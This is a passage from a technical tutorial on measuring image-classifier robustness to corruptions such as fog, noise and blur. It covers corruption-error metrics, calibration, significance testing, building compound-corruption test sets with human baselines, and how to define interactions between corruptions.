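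relative CE(c) = [sum of E(s, c) − 5 × clean E] / [sum of R(s, c) − 5 × clean R].

A's clean error is 5% and the reference network's is 20%. In fog, A's relative CE is (50 − 25)/(180 − 100), or 31.3%. Under noise it is (100 − 25)/(260 − 100), or 46.9%. The relative mCE is the average of the two, 39.1%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by a reference network's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. They use AlexNet but note that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, which would make mCE a plain average error. The choice of baseline affects how much each corruption counts. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, so cutting a classifier's average error by one point improves its CE by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. Correlated corruptions, such as the three kinds of noise, unbalance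 the average further.

Readers also need to check which reference a paper uses. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, uses the network VGG16-BN as its reference instead of AlexNet, so VGG16-BN scores 1.00. ConvNeXt scores 0.75 and MnasNet 1.85, although MnasNet's clean accuracy is above 97%. The name of a metric can also be misleading. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures, uses "relative corruption error" for the loss relative to what the picture contributes to the model's performance, and this metric ranks models differently from mCE.

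### A better mCE with a worse relative mCE

The first ImageNet-C results are now history, but they show clearly how the two averages can disagree. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6 | 111.1 |
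| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

VGG-11 has a better mCE than AlexNet but a much worse relative mCE. For example, Gaussian noise raised AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points, and VGG-11's from 31.0% to about 85.9%, an increase of 54.9. VGG-11's lead shrank from 12.5 points on clean photographs to less than three under noise. It still made slightly fewer mistakes than AlexNet, so its CE is 97 (85.9/88.6), but its error rose more, so its relative CE is 122 (54.9/45.1).

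Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that better clean accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE. Other designs did better, such as DenseNet-121, which makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but has a lower mCE and relative mCE.

mCE, or simply error under the expected conditions, matters more to someone choosing a classifier to use, because the number of mistakes is what matters in practice. Relative mCE is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design does more than raise accuracy everywhere. But a classifier that guesses at random can also score well on relative mCE. It does equally badly on clean and corrupted images, so its relative mCE is about 0 and its retained share is about 100%.

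### Why corruption error does not rank a model's weaknesses

In the 2019 results, ResNet-50 has a CE of 57 for brightness and 89 for glass blur. Each CE is relative to AlexNet's error on the same corruption, so 57 means that ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet under brightness changes. Ranking corruptions by CE therefore doesn't necessarily rank them by ResNet-50's own error. Hendrycks and Dietterich also published AlexNet's average error on each corruption, and multiplying it by the CE, taken as a percentage, gives ResNet-50's own error to within about half a percentage point.

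| Corruption | ResNet-50's CE | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error | ResNet-50's accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 89 | 82.6% | 74% | 50 points |
| Elastic stretching | 85 | 64.6% | 55% | 31 points |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 92.3% | 77% | 53 points |
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 88.6% | 71% | 47 points |
| Brightness | 57 | 56.5% | 32% | 8 points |

A corruption can have a high CE even if it lowers ResNet-50's accuracy relatively little. Glass blur has a higher CE than brightness and also hurts accuracy far more, but elastic stretching has the second-highest CE of all 15 corruptions and one of the five smallest accuracy drops. Its CE is high because AlexNet's error on stretched images is comparatively low. The mismatch is larger with relative CE, which is 146 for elastic stretching and 107 for impulse noise, even though impulse noise lowers accuracy more.

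Accuracy drops are the right figures for ranking one classifier's weaknesses. Corruption error (CE) is suitable for comparing several classifiers on the same corruption, since their scores share a denominator.

### What the averages hide

An mCE averages over severities and then over corruptions, and either step can lose useful information. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested two networks that process images at several scales, Multigrid and MSDNet. Their mCEs were almost equal, at 73.3 and 73.6, but Multigrid was noticeably better on noisy images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich denoised the images before ResNet-50 classified them, the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that denoising probably also removed fine detail from images that had no noise, which cancelled out the gains on noisy ones.

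Averaging over severities can change which corruption appears worst. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) tested a small network that identifies 12 healthy and diseased conditions of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. They froze the network and applied five corruptions to 1,870 test photographs. Its accuracy on the uncorrupted photographs was 99.57%.

| Corruption | Mean drop (points) | Mean accuracy, severities 1–5 | Accuracy at severity 5 |
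|---|---|---|---|
| Brightening | 43.18 | 56.40% | 23.85% |
| Noise | 36.20 | 63.37% | 20.16% |
| Darkening | 33.69 | 65.88% | 23.21% |
| Gaussian blur | 9.18 | 90.40% | 64.06% |
| JPEG compression | 7.72 | 91.85% | 67.81% |

Noise lowers accuracy the most at severity 5, but brightening has the largest mean drop. With noise, accuracy is still 97.11% at severity 2, then falls to 67.33% at severity 3 and 20.16% at severity 5. Brightening lowers it to 90.21% at severity 1. A farmer whose phone camera is slightly noisy therefore has little to worry about, but the network will misclassify about one in ten slightly overexposed photos.

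The mean loss of 7.72 points for JPEG compression is misleading in a different way, because the network doesn't lose close to that amount at any single severity. Accuracy averages 97.9% over severities 1 to 4, then drops to 67.81% at severity 5. Weighting the severities equally also implies that severity 5 is as common in use as severity 1, which is rarely true.

Mandal and colleagues attribute the pattern to their training photographs, which they took under controlled lighting and stored as JPEGs. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the network on brighter or noisier images.

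A published evaluation should report results at every severity for each corruption and give the worst result alongside the mean. *VLM-RobustBench* similarly uses the worst-case drop and the rate of severe failures to judge the risks of deployment. AgroVisNet's worst-case drop is 79.4 points, under noise at severity 5, which is more than twice its mean drop under noise.

### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

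A classifier that becomes less accurate in snow is easier to manage if its confidence falls too, because the system around it can then slow down or ask a person. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. The tester sorts the predictions into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

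ECE = sum over groups of (share of images in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on 600 images and gets 90% of them right, and is 80% confident on another 400 and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 percentage points.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues measured accuracy and ECE for their traffic-sign networks on CURE-TSR. In light snow, the training method made little difference. At severity 2, a network with adversarial training (training on images with small changes designed to fool the network) had 96.6% accuracy and an ECE of 4.7%. One of the networks trained on generated snow had 97.2% accuracy and an ECE of 4.1%.

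At severity 5 the methods differed much more. Plain and adversarial training both gave less than 70% accuracy and an ECE above 30%, while three methods that used generated snow gave about 76% accuracy and an ECE of around 20%. Even the better networks were far too confident in heavy snow.

The AugMix network, which got only 29.7% of signs right in the heaviest rain, also had the worst ECE there, at 54.6%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 84%. A system that flagged only low-confidence predictions for review would probably have missed many of the network's mistakes.

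The severity of the training images also mattered. In mild snow (severity 2), one method was better calibrated after training on mild snow than on severe snow, with an ECE of 3.6% against 4.1%. Training on severe snow generally added two or three points of accuracy at severity 5. But in the heaviest rain, the same method was 7.4 points more accurate after mild training than after severe training.

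### How much of a difference could be chance?

A test set is a sample of photographs, and a different sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For accuracy p on n separate photographs, the standard error is

√[p × (1 − p) / n].

At 80% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 79.2% to 80.8%. For AgroVisNet's 67.33% on 1,870 images, the standard error is 1.1 points. Chance cannot explain the fall from 97.11% at the previous noise level, but the 0.64-point difference between brightening and darkening at severity 5 is too small to support a conclusion.

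Testing 10,000 photographs at five severities gives 50,000 results, but these are not independent, because a photograph that is hard to classify at severity 1 is usually hard at severity 5 too. Treating the results as independent can understate the standard error of the average by a factor of up to 2.2.

Two classifiers tested on the same photographs should be compared with a paired calculation. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, X and Y are both right on 7,800 and both wrong on 1,700, while X alone is right on 200 and Y alone on 300. X then scores 80% and Y scores 81%. Only the 500 images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong distinguish the two, so the standard error of the difference is about √500 / 10,000, or 0.22 points, and Y's one-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Treating the scores as independent samples would give a standard error of 0.56 points, and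 the same lead could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test is a standard paired test for such counts.

For averages such as mCE, resampling by image is easier. The tester draws 10,000 photographs at random from the original 10,000, allowing repeats, and includes every corrupted copy of each one drawn. They recalculate the difference between the two classifiers, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range covering the middle 95% of the results. The same method can be used to estimate the uncertainty of an interaction estimate.

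These calculations apply to two particular trained networks. A claim that one training method is better than another also has to account for variation between training runs, because the same method with a new random seed (the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the images) produces a slightly different network. Mandal and colleagues trained AgroVisNet with five seeds, and its clean accuracy ranged from 99.47% to 99.68%. They trained six other networks with the same seeds, and AgroVisNet scored higher in all 30 comparisons, by an average of 0.33 to 0.61 points depending on the other network.

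All six margins were significant in a paired t-test after correcting for six comparisons. None were significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the signs and ranks of the differences. With five pairs, one per seed, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, however consistent the result. It needs at least six seeds to get below 0.05, or eight with the same correction.

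However, using more seeds does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test photographs. All five AgroVisNet runs used the same 1,870 test images, and the margins are only 6 to 11 images. The comparisons also used clean photographs, so they do not show which network is most robust.

Variation between training runs can be much larger under corruption. *uTHCD-C* reports an mCE of 0.75 ± 0.03 (standard deviation) for ConvNeXt but 1.85 ± 0.33 for MnasNet over five splits of its data into training and test images. The margin can also differ between corruptions. For one network in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), it is ±1.3 points for brightness and ±0.6 for glass blur.

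A non-significant difference does not show that two methods perform equally well. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared adding one random version of the weather to each training image with searching for the most damaging version, which takes more compute. In the heaviest snow, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from 1.3 points in favor of one method to 1.9 points in favor of the other, which is compatible with no difference or with a useful one.

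At severity 5, the cheap method showed no statistically significant drop in performance in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the heaviest rain, it was 4.1 points less accurate, with an interval from 1.0 to 7.2 points, although the paper describes the method as having no significant drop at this severity. The rain comparison probably matters most for a car that has to read signs in the rain.

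### ImageNet-C scores of current models

Today's strongest image models are much larger than the 2019 networks and are trained on far more data. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several of them by freezing each one and training a simple classifier on top with clean ImageNet photographs. Lower ImageNet-C scores are better.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 |
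| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0% | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 31.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 33.0 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 40.0 |

Clean accuracy predicts these scores poorly. SigLIP 2 is 0.7 points more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs but does much worse under corruption. Smaller models do even worse. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 for CPolyNeXt-L (57 million parameters) and 42.6 for CAFormer-B36 (99 million), while DINOv3 has seven billion parameters. The two papers followed different test procedures, so the gap is approximate.

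A single score per model doesn't show whether DINOv3's lead comes from noise, blur or weather. *NEO* (2025) reports accuracy on each corruption separately for two sizes of the vision transformer, a common network design. Without any adaptation, the large version scored 44.8% under glass blur, 55.0% under zoom blur and 66.3% in snow, while the small version scored 22.9%, 32.5% and 43.6%. The large version scored about 22 points higher on each, but the order of difficulty was the same for both.

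*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) has results on all 15 corruptions for CLIP, an older but still widely used model that matches images with text. Its unadapted accuracies were:

| Family | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 13.0%, shot 14.4%, impulse 13.7% |
| Blur | defocus 24.1%, glass 15.8%, motion 25.0%, zoom 26.6% |
| Weather | snow 32.6%, frost 30.7%, fog 37.0%, brightness 55.0% |
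| Digital | contrast 17.6%, elastic stretching 13.6%, pixelation 33.0%, JPEG 33.5% |

The average is 25.7%, but results for individual corruptions span 42 points. Elastic stretching is about as damaging as noise here, although it was one of the milder corruptions for ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because papers on adaptation often test only the highest severity.

A good ImageNet-C score is also harder to interpret for a model trained on billions of web images, because those images may include similar corruptions. *LAION-C*, a benchmark from 2025, uses six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to such models. These distortions were difficult for the models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini, though the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

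Other work measures the robustness of a model's internal description of an image instead of its final label. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common image change, such as JPEG compression and brightness adjustment. They found that the descriptions were generally not robust, and that measuring this robustness could predict how the changes affect tasks such as classification.

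Some of the newest per-corruption results are for answering questions about video, not classification. In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 openly available models under 12 synthetic corruptions. Qwen3.6, one of the two best overall, answered 80.3% of the questions correctly on corrupted videos, 7.8 points lower than on clean versions of the same videos. It scored 86.0% on videos with bit errors and 74.2% on videos with a view partly blocked by glass. But each set of questions was paired with only one corruption, so some of that 12-point gap may reflect easier questions. For each corruption, the drop in accuracy from clean versions of the same videos would be a fairer measure.

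He et al. also compared the models on real driving footage. MiniCPM-V 4.5 beat the similarly sized Cosmos-Reason2 in synthetic rain, snow, fog and darkness, but Cosmos-Reason2 did better in all four conditions in the real footage.

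## Building test images with several corruptions at once

To test a classifier on photographs with several corruptions at once, such as fog and noise, a tester has to decide which corruptions may occur together, how many to apply to each image, how strong to make them, and in what order to apply them.

### Which corruptions, how many and how strong

Test images should combine corruptions that are likely to occur together where the classifier will be used, because many corruptions share a cause. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, give the example of photography in poor light. A camera can collect more light by opening its aperture, which puts more of the scene out of focus, or by exposing for longer, which blurs anything that moves. It can also amplify the signal, which makes noise more visible. Photos of dark scenes therefore often have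 defocus, motion blur and noise together, and correcting one tends to worsen another. A test for night use should combine darkness with blur and noise, but heavy sensor noise in bright sunshine is rarely worth testing.

Other combinations make no sense for a particular photograph. In *Test-Time Training for Robust Text-Guided Open-Vocabulary Object Counting*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Robust-TOOC, a benchmark for programs that count whatever objects a user names. They used GPT-4o and human checkers to sort its photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, and added rain or fog only to suitable outdoor ones.

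Published compound images combine two to six corruptions. The damage accumulates, so severity has to decrease as the number of corruptions increases. Drenkow and colleagues used five corruptions per test set and allowed only severities 0, 1 and 2, to keep the images interpretable. The average severity of each corruption was below 1, but ResNet-50's accuracy still fell from 76.1% on clean images to between 27.9% and 49.4% on their ten test sets. Pairs of corruptions at low severity are a sensible starting point.

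### Following light through a camera

Combined corruptions are more realistic when applied in the order they arise as a camera takes a picture. Weather and lighting affect the light before it reaches the lens. Poor focus and movement during the exposure then blur the image, and the sensor adds noise. Finally, software adjusts the colours and compresses the file. Adding noise before blur makes a test image unrealistic, because the simulated blur smooths out noise that a real sensor would add afterwards.

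Becker and colleagues sort corruptions by a similar sequence of sources: the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing software, and data transfer faults. They also point out that corruptions that look the same can come from different sources. Defocus and motion blur arise before the sensor records the image, but a camera's software can also smooth a picture afterwards, so the name "blur" is not enough to place a corruption in the sequence. Low contrast is also ambiguous because it may come from fog or from later processing.

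### A fixed sequence and a random mixture

The smart-glasses study by Corti and colleagues uses a four-stage version of the camera sequence. Each image receives at most one corruption from each stage, at severity 1 or 2.

| Stage | Available corruptions | Settings, including none |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | brightness | 3 |
| Blur | defocus, Gaussian | 5 |
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, speckle, impulse | 9 |
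| Digital | saturation, pixelation, contrast | 7 |

Multiplying the number of settings in each stage gives 3 × 5 × 9 × 7 = 945 "mixtures". One of these is the clean image and 20 have a single corruption, which leaves 924 compound settings. Despite their names, the weather stage has no fog, rain or snow, and the digital stage has no compression, so the scheme is a useful template but simulates bad weather poorly.

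Corti and colleagues credit the protocol to Drenkow and colleagues, and both studies use the same ten corruptions at the same severities. However, Corti and colleagues apply the corruptions in a fixed order based on the stages of a camera, while Drenkow and colleagues drew ten random graphs, each connecting five of the corruptions with arrows. An arrow from contrast to noise means that the contrast change comes first and that its severity influences the severity of the noise. The order in these graphs need not follow the stages of a camera, and one image can receive several kinds of noise. For the camera order, Corti and colleagues also cite Real-ESRGAN, a 2021 method for restoring degraded images.

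Robust-TOOC uses a looser recipe for its mixed set, combining two or three of its five basic corruptions at random: rain, fog, darkness, Gaussian noise and salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels). This allows ten pairs and ten triples. The published recipe doesn't specify the order in which corruptions are applied, so rain could be drawn on top of sensor noise.

Ma and colleagues were otherwise careful. They kept the original object annotations, fixed the random seeds so that others can reproduce the images, and made the fog thicken with distance. They avoided AI image generators, which can distort or remove small objects and so make the recorded counts wrong. The mixed set is a reasonable test of whether a program still works in messy conditions, but the four-stage scheme is better for diagnosis because every corruption has a known place in it.

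### Counting the combinations

Fixing the order also saves a great deal of testing. Take three corruptions, each with severities 1 to 5 or absent:

| Corruptions present | Combinations of type and severity | Possible orders | Ordered combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Two | 75 | 2 | 150 |
| Three | 125 | 6 | 750 |
| Total | 216 | | 916 |

If each of three corruptions is either absent or at one of five severities, a full crossed design with a fixed order has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions of each photograph. Trying every order raises this to 916. With 10,000 photographs, the fixed order requires 2.16 million classifications and trying every order requires 9.16 million. A fourth corruption raises the number of versions per photograph to 1,296 with a fixed order and 18,321 with every order. Most of the extra sequences could not happen in a camera. Where the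 real order is uncertain, the tester can try both orders at a few severities.

### Why a random mixture cannot identify the cause

Suppose a classifier averages 85% accuracy on five single-corruption test sets but scores 55% on images that each combine two or three of those corruptions at random. The 55% score alone is not enough to identify the cause of the drop. The images may simply be more damaged overall, one very harmful corruption could account for most of the drop, or a particular pair could do more harm than its separate effects predict.

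Splitting the results by corruption does not solve the problem, because the corruptions are correlated. In a Robust-TOOC-style recipe where all 20 combinations are equally common, fog appears in ten. Gaussian noise appears in four of those ten and in six of the ten without fog. If Gaussian noise lowers accuracy by 20 points and nothing else has any effect, accuracy will be four points higher on the foggy images than on the rest, and fog will seem to help.

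Recording the severities allows a better analysis. Drenkow and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from the severities whether a network would classify an image correctly, and used the known graph to adjust for corruptions that varied together. They then estimated how much accuracy changed when one corruption rose from severity 0 to 1. For each network, the estimates differed by less than one point on average from the changes measured by regenerating the images with that severity fixed.

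Those effects are specific to a particular mixture, however. On its own, impulse noise lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points, and a contrast change lowers it by 14.1. In one mixture that contains both, impulse noise lowers it by 12.4 points and the contrast change by 27.2. This reversal does not by itself show that the corruptions interact, because a network that already fails on many images has fewer correct answers left to lose, and changing one severity in these graphs can also change the severities that depend on it.

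A more direct remedy is to build each compound image along with all its simpler versions. To combine fog at severity 2 with noise at severity 3, the tester needs the same photograph clean, with fog only, with noise only, and with both. Three corruptions require eight versions. The tester should use the same fog pattern and noise seed in every version that includes them, and record both along with the severities and the order in which the corruptions were applied.

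Adding the clean and single-corruption versions of each photograph can make a mixed-corruption test set only modestly larger. Corti and colleagues tested 63 mixtures on the same 10,000 photographs, or 630,000 images in all. The clean version and all 20 single-corruption versions would add at most 210,000 images, a third more.

### Matching sets by difficulty

Even with these controls, a compound set is usually harder than the separate sets, so a classifier may do badly on it because it does badly on anything hard. The tester can also control for this by lowering the severities in the compound set until it is as difficult as the separate sets. If two classifiers then score equally on the separate sets but differ on the compound set, general difficulty is less likely to explain the difference.

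This requires a measure of difficulty, which image-similarity measures do not provide. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* used them to set the levels of its six sensor faults, but at severity 5 those faults were often harsher than the ImageNet-C corruptions at the same level. Quality scores computed without the clean original do not measure difficulty either. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) compared four such scores with the accuracy of three networks across the 75 ImageNet-C settings. The rank correlations were between 0.01 and 0.43, so two sets with equal quality scores could differ greatly in difficulty.

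A tester could instead match the sets on a reference network's accuracy, but Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object that the scale would then reflect that network's peculiarities. They measure difficulty by human performance:

difficulty score = (mean L on distorted images − mean L on undistorted images) / standard deviation of L on undistorted images.

Here L is the logit of a person's accuracy p, ln[p / (1 − p)], which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. If L averages 2.9 on undistorted images (about 95% accuracy) with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.9 on distorted images (about 71%), the score is (0.9 − 2.9) / 0.5 = −4. Two corruptions with the same score are about equally hard for people, though not necessarily for a classifier.

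Matching can also hide the extra harm that corruptions do in combination. Suppose that fog and noise at severity 3 each leave a reference network with 80% accuracy when applied alone, but leave it with 40% when applied together. To bring the compound set back to 80%, the tester might have to reduce both to severity 1. The scores would then be equal and would no longer show the joint harm. Continuously Changing Corruptions, a benchmark for classifiers that adapt in use, has this limitation because it holds the difficulty of its corruption pairs constant. Matched results are best reported alongside unmatched ones, with the severities of both.

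### Can anyone still see the object?

A bus may be visible under fog or noise alone but not under both. The label "bus" still fits the original photograph, but nothing in the corrupted image supports it, so we can't learn anything about the classifier from a wrong answer. A single corruption can also hide the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because it often obscures the object.

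If one classifier mislabels a corrupted image but another labels it correctly, that is one sign that the object is still recognizable. In the earlier example, classifier A scored 75% on the compound set and B scored 50%. B therefore mislabeled 50 of every 100 images, and A labeled at least 25 of those correctly. Apart from any lucky guesses, those images still contain enough information to identify the object.

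*LAION-C* applies the same idea by training a large network on images with the benchmark's own distortions. The network's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images broken into bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images covered with stickers. Most of the images therefore kept usable information, though perhaps in cues people would not use. The remaining errors are harder to interpret because the network may have failed to learn.

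Human tests are the most direct check on whether the label is still visible. The largest of the studies described here is *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, by Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024). Its network results are now history, but its design is still useful. Shen and colleagues argue that a fixed setting can have opposite effects on different images, because brightening makes objects harder to see in a bright picture and easier to see in a dark one. They therefore measured the visual change in each image as

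change = max(0, 1 − VIF),

where VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. A value of 0 means no loss and 1 means total loss.

The researchers tested 14 corruptions, one at a time, on 7,718 online participants. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Nobody saw the same photograph twice, corrupted or not. The participants made about 70,000 judgements on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals. The researchers then plotted accuracy against visual change for people and for 21 networks.

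No network matched human accuracy across the whole range of visual change, and the largest gaps were for blur. Under Gaussian noise, the best three networks outperformed people only when the change exceeded 0.85. When Shen and colleagues divided the range into 40 intervals, ImageNet-C's images covered only 33% of them for motion blur and 59% for brightness. Human accuracy fell in much the same way across four kinds of noise, and likewise across five kinds of blur, so a tester may not need separate human data for every variant. That finding concerns single corruptions and may not hold for combinations.

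The 2025 human baseline for *LAION-C* comes from 19 participants and 11,400 laboratory trials. The best models matched or beat the best people overall. They were far ahead on stickers, overlaid shapes and checkerboard lighting, but people beat every model on the strongest vertical-line distortion. Participants had 2.5 seconds to view each image, and the distortions differed from those used in 2024, so the difference between the 2024 and 2025 results does not by itself measure progress.

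In 2026, Xu and colleagues reanalysed older human data on 65 combinations of distortion type and level, with four people for each. People did better than chance in 54 of these combinations. When Xu and colleagues grouped the combinations statistically, those at chance level formed a separate group, which they interpret as containing little or no recognisable information.

All three studies distorted each image in only one way, so testers have to collect their own human baseline for compound images. Showing people 200 of the most severe compound images, with the classifier's list of possible labels, would estimate human accuracy to within about four percentage points if they recognise 90%. Having other people label the clean versions would separate the effect of the corruption from that of photographs that were already ambiguous. Automatic quality thresholds can help to select images for human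 review, but they are a poor substitute for that review because they are only weakly related to accuracy.

If many images fail the human check, the simplest response is to lower the severities. The tester can also remove individual images, but must then remove the same photographs from the clean and per-corruption sets. An image that fails the human check may still be useful, as the results on stickers show, so accuracy on the full set is worth reporting too.

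### Processing errors that look like interactions

When software combines corruptions such as fog and noise in one image, it can introduce damage that comes from neither. If the single-corruption versions don't have this damage, its effect can be mistaken for an interaction between the corruptions.

Repeated clipping can erase image detail when corruptions are combined. Ordinary image files store pixel values from 0 to 255, and corruption software usually clips values outside that range to the nearest limit. Suppose one step adds 100 to every pixel and the next subtracts 100. Pixels of 200 and 240 should come out unchanged, but if the software clips after the first step, both become 255 and then 155, so the difference between them is lost. A real sensor also clips, but only once, when it records the light. The tester should keep intermediate values as unrestricted decimals, clip them where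 the sensor would, and round them only when saving the file.

Resizing between steps causes a different error. Corti and colleagues deliberately shrank some images after corrupting them and found that shot noise faded as the resolution fell, while brightness and contrast changes remained visible. Averaging each block of four pixels into one halves independent random noise. If a tester shrinks the compound images after adding noise but does not shrink the noise-only images, the combination will look milder than it is. Resizing every photograph once, before the first corruption, avoids this.

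Saving to JPEG after each step can do much more harm. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared ImageNet-C corruptions applied in memory with the same corruptions in the benchmark's distributed JPEG files. The table gives average accuracy over five severities for an ordinary network and the same design trained on noisy images.

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG | Noise-trained, in memory | Noise-trained, JPEG |
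|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 36.6% | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 34.3% | 67.5% | 38.8% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 34.7% | 66.4% | 37.7% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 31.1% | 43.4% | 32.9% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 19.3% | 39.4% | 29.8% |

At severity 5 of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% on images kept in memory to 10% on the JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. If a tester kept the noise-only images in memory but saved the compound ones as JPEGs, this network could lose dozens of points for reasons unrelated to the second corruption. Comparing the distributed noise-only JPEGs with compound images kept in memory could instead hide a real interaction. Taori and colleagues list the two forms as separate corruptions for this reason.

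For a compound test, the tester should generate the clean, single-corruption and compound versions of the images with the same software and save them in a lossless format such as PNG. If compression is one of the corruptions, the tester should apply it once, after the others. Comparing results with published ImageNet-C scores still requires the distributed ImageNet-C files.

Two quick tests catch most of these errors. The software that combines corruptions should return the clean image unchanged when every severity is set to 0. When only one corruption is on, the output should match the corresponding image in that corruption's separate test set pixel for pixel.

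## Telling an interaction from accumulated damage

Photographs with both fog and noise are usually harder to classify than photographs with only one of them, simply because they have taken more damage. An interaction is a narrower finding. It means that accuracy on the compound set differs from the no-interaction prediction, which is the accuracy that a stated rule predicts from the effect of each corruption alone. The smallest test that can show an interaction is a two-by-two crossed design, which puts the same photographs through every combination of two fog settings and two noise settings. Here is one with invented results:

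| | No noise | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| No fog | 95% | 80% |
| Fog | 90% | 70% |

### Three rules and three predictions

The simplest way to predict accuracy under both corruptions is to add the separate drops. Fog alone lowers accuracy by 5 points and noise alone by 15, so together they should lower it by 20 points, to 75%.

A tester can instead multiply the shares of clean accuracy that the classifier keeps under each corruption. It keeps 94.7% in fog (90/95) and 84.2% under noise (80/95), so it should keep 94.7% × 84.2%, or 79.8%, under both. Multiplying that share by the clean accuracy of 95% gives a predicted accuracy of 75.8%.

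We can also work with odds, the number of right answers for every wrong one. The odds are 19 on clean images, 9 in fog and 4 under noise, so fog multiplies the odds by 9/19 and noise by 4/19. Together they should reduce the odds to 19 × 9/19 × 4/19 = 1.89, which is an accuracy of 65.5%. Statisticians usually take logarithms, so that they can add changes in log-odds instead of multiplying odds.

Let c be clean accuracy, f accuracy in fog, n accuracy under noise, and L(p) the log-odds ln[p/(1 − p)]. The measured accuracy under fog and noise together is 70%.

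| Rule | Formula | Prediction | Measured minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the drops | f + n − c | 75.0% | −5.0 points |
| Multiply retained shares | f × n / c | 75.8% | −5.8 points |
| Add changes in log-odds | L(f) + L(n) − L(c), converted back to accuracy | 65.5% | +4.5 points |

The same 70% is worse than two of the rules predict and better than the third predicts. Anyone claiming that fog and noise interact therefore has to say which rule they used. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction on the same three scales for trials that test two treatments at once.

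The word "multiplicative" is ambiguous because researchers can also multiply error rates. Fog doubles the classifier's errors, from 5% to 10%, and noise quadruples them, to 20%. Under this definition, the two together would multiply errors by eight, to 40%, for a predicted accuracy of only 60%.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this problem, long familiar in epidemiology, with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Adding the increases predicts 1.5%, far below the measured risk, while multiplying the risk ratios predicts 5.8%, which is above it. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both exposures have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. Saying that two corruptions "interact" therefore adds little to saying that both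 do harm, unless the report names the rule used to predict their combined effect.

### What each rule assumes

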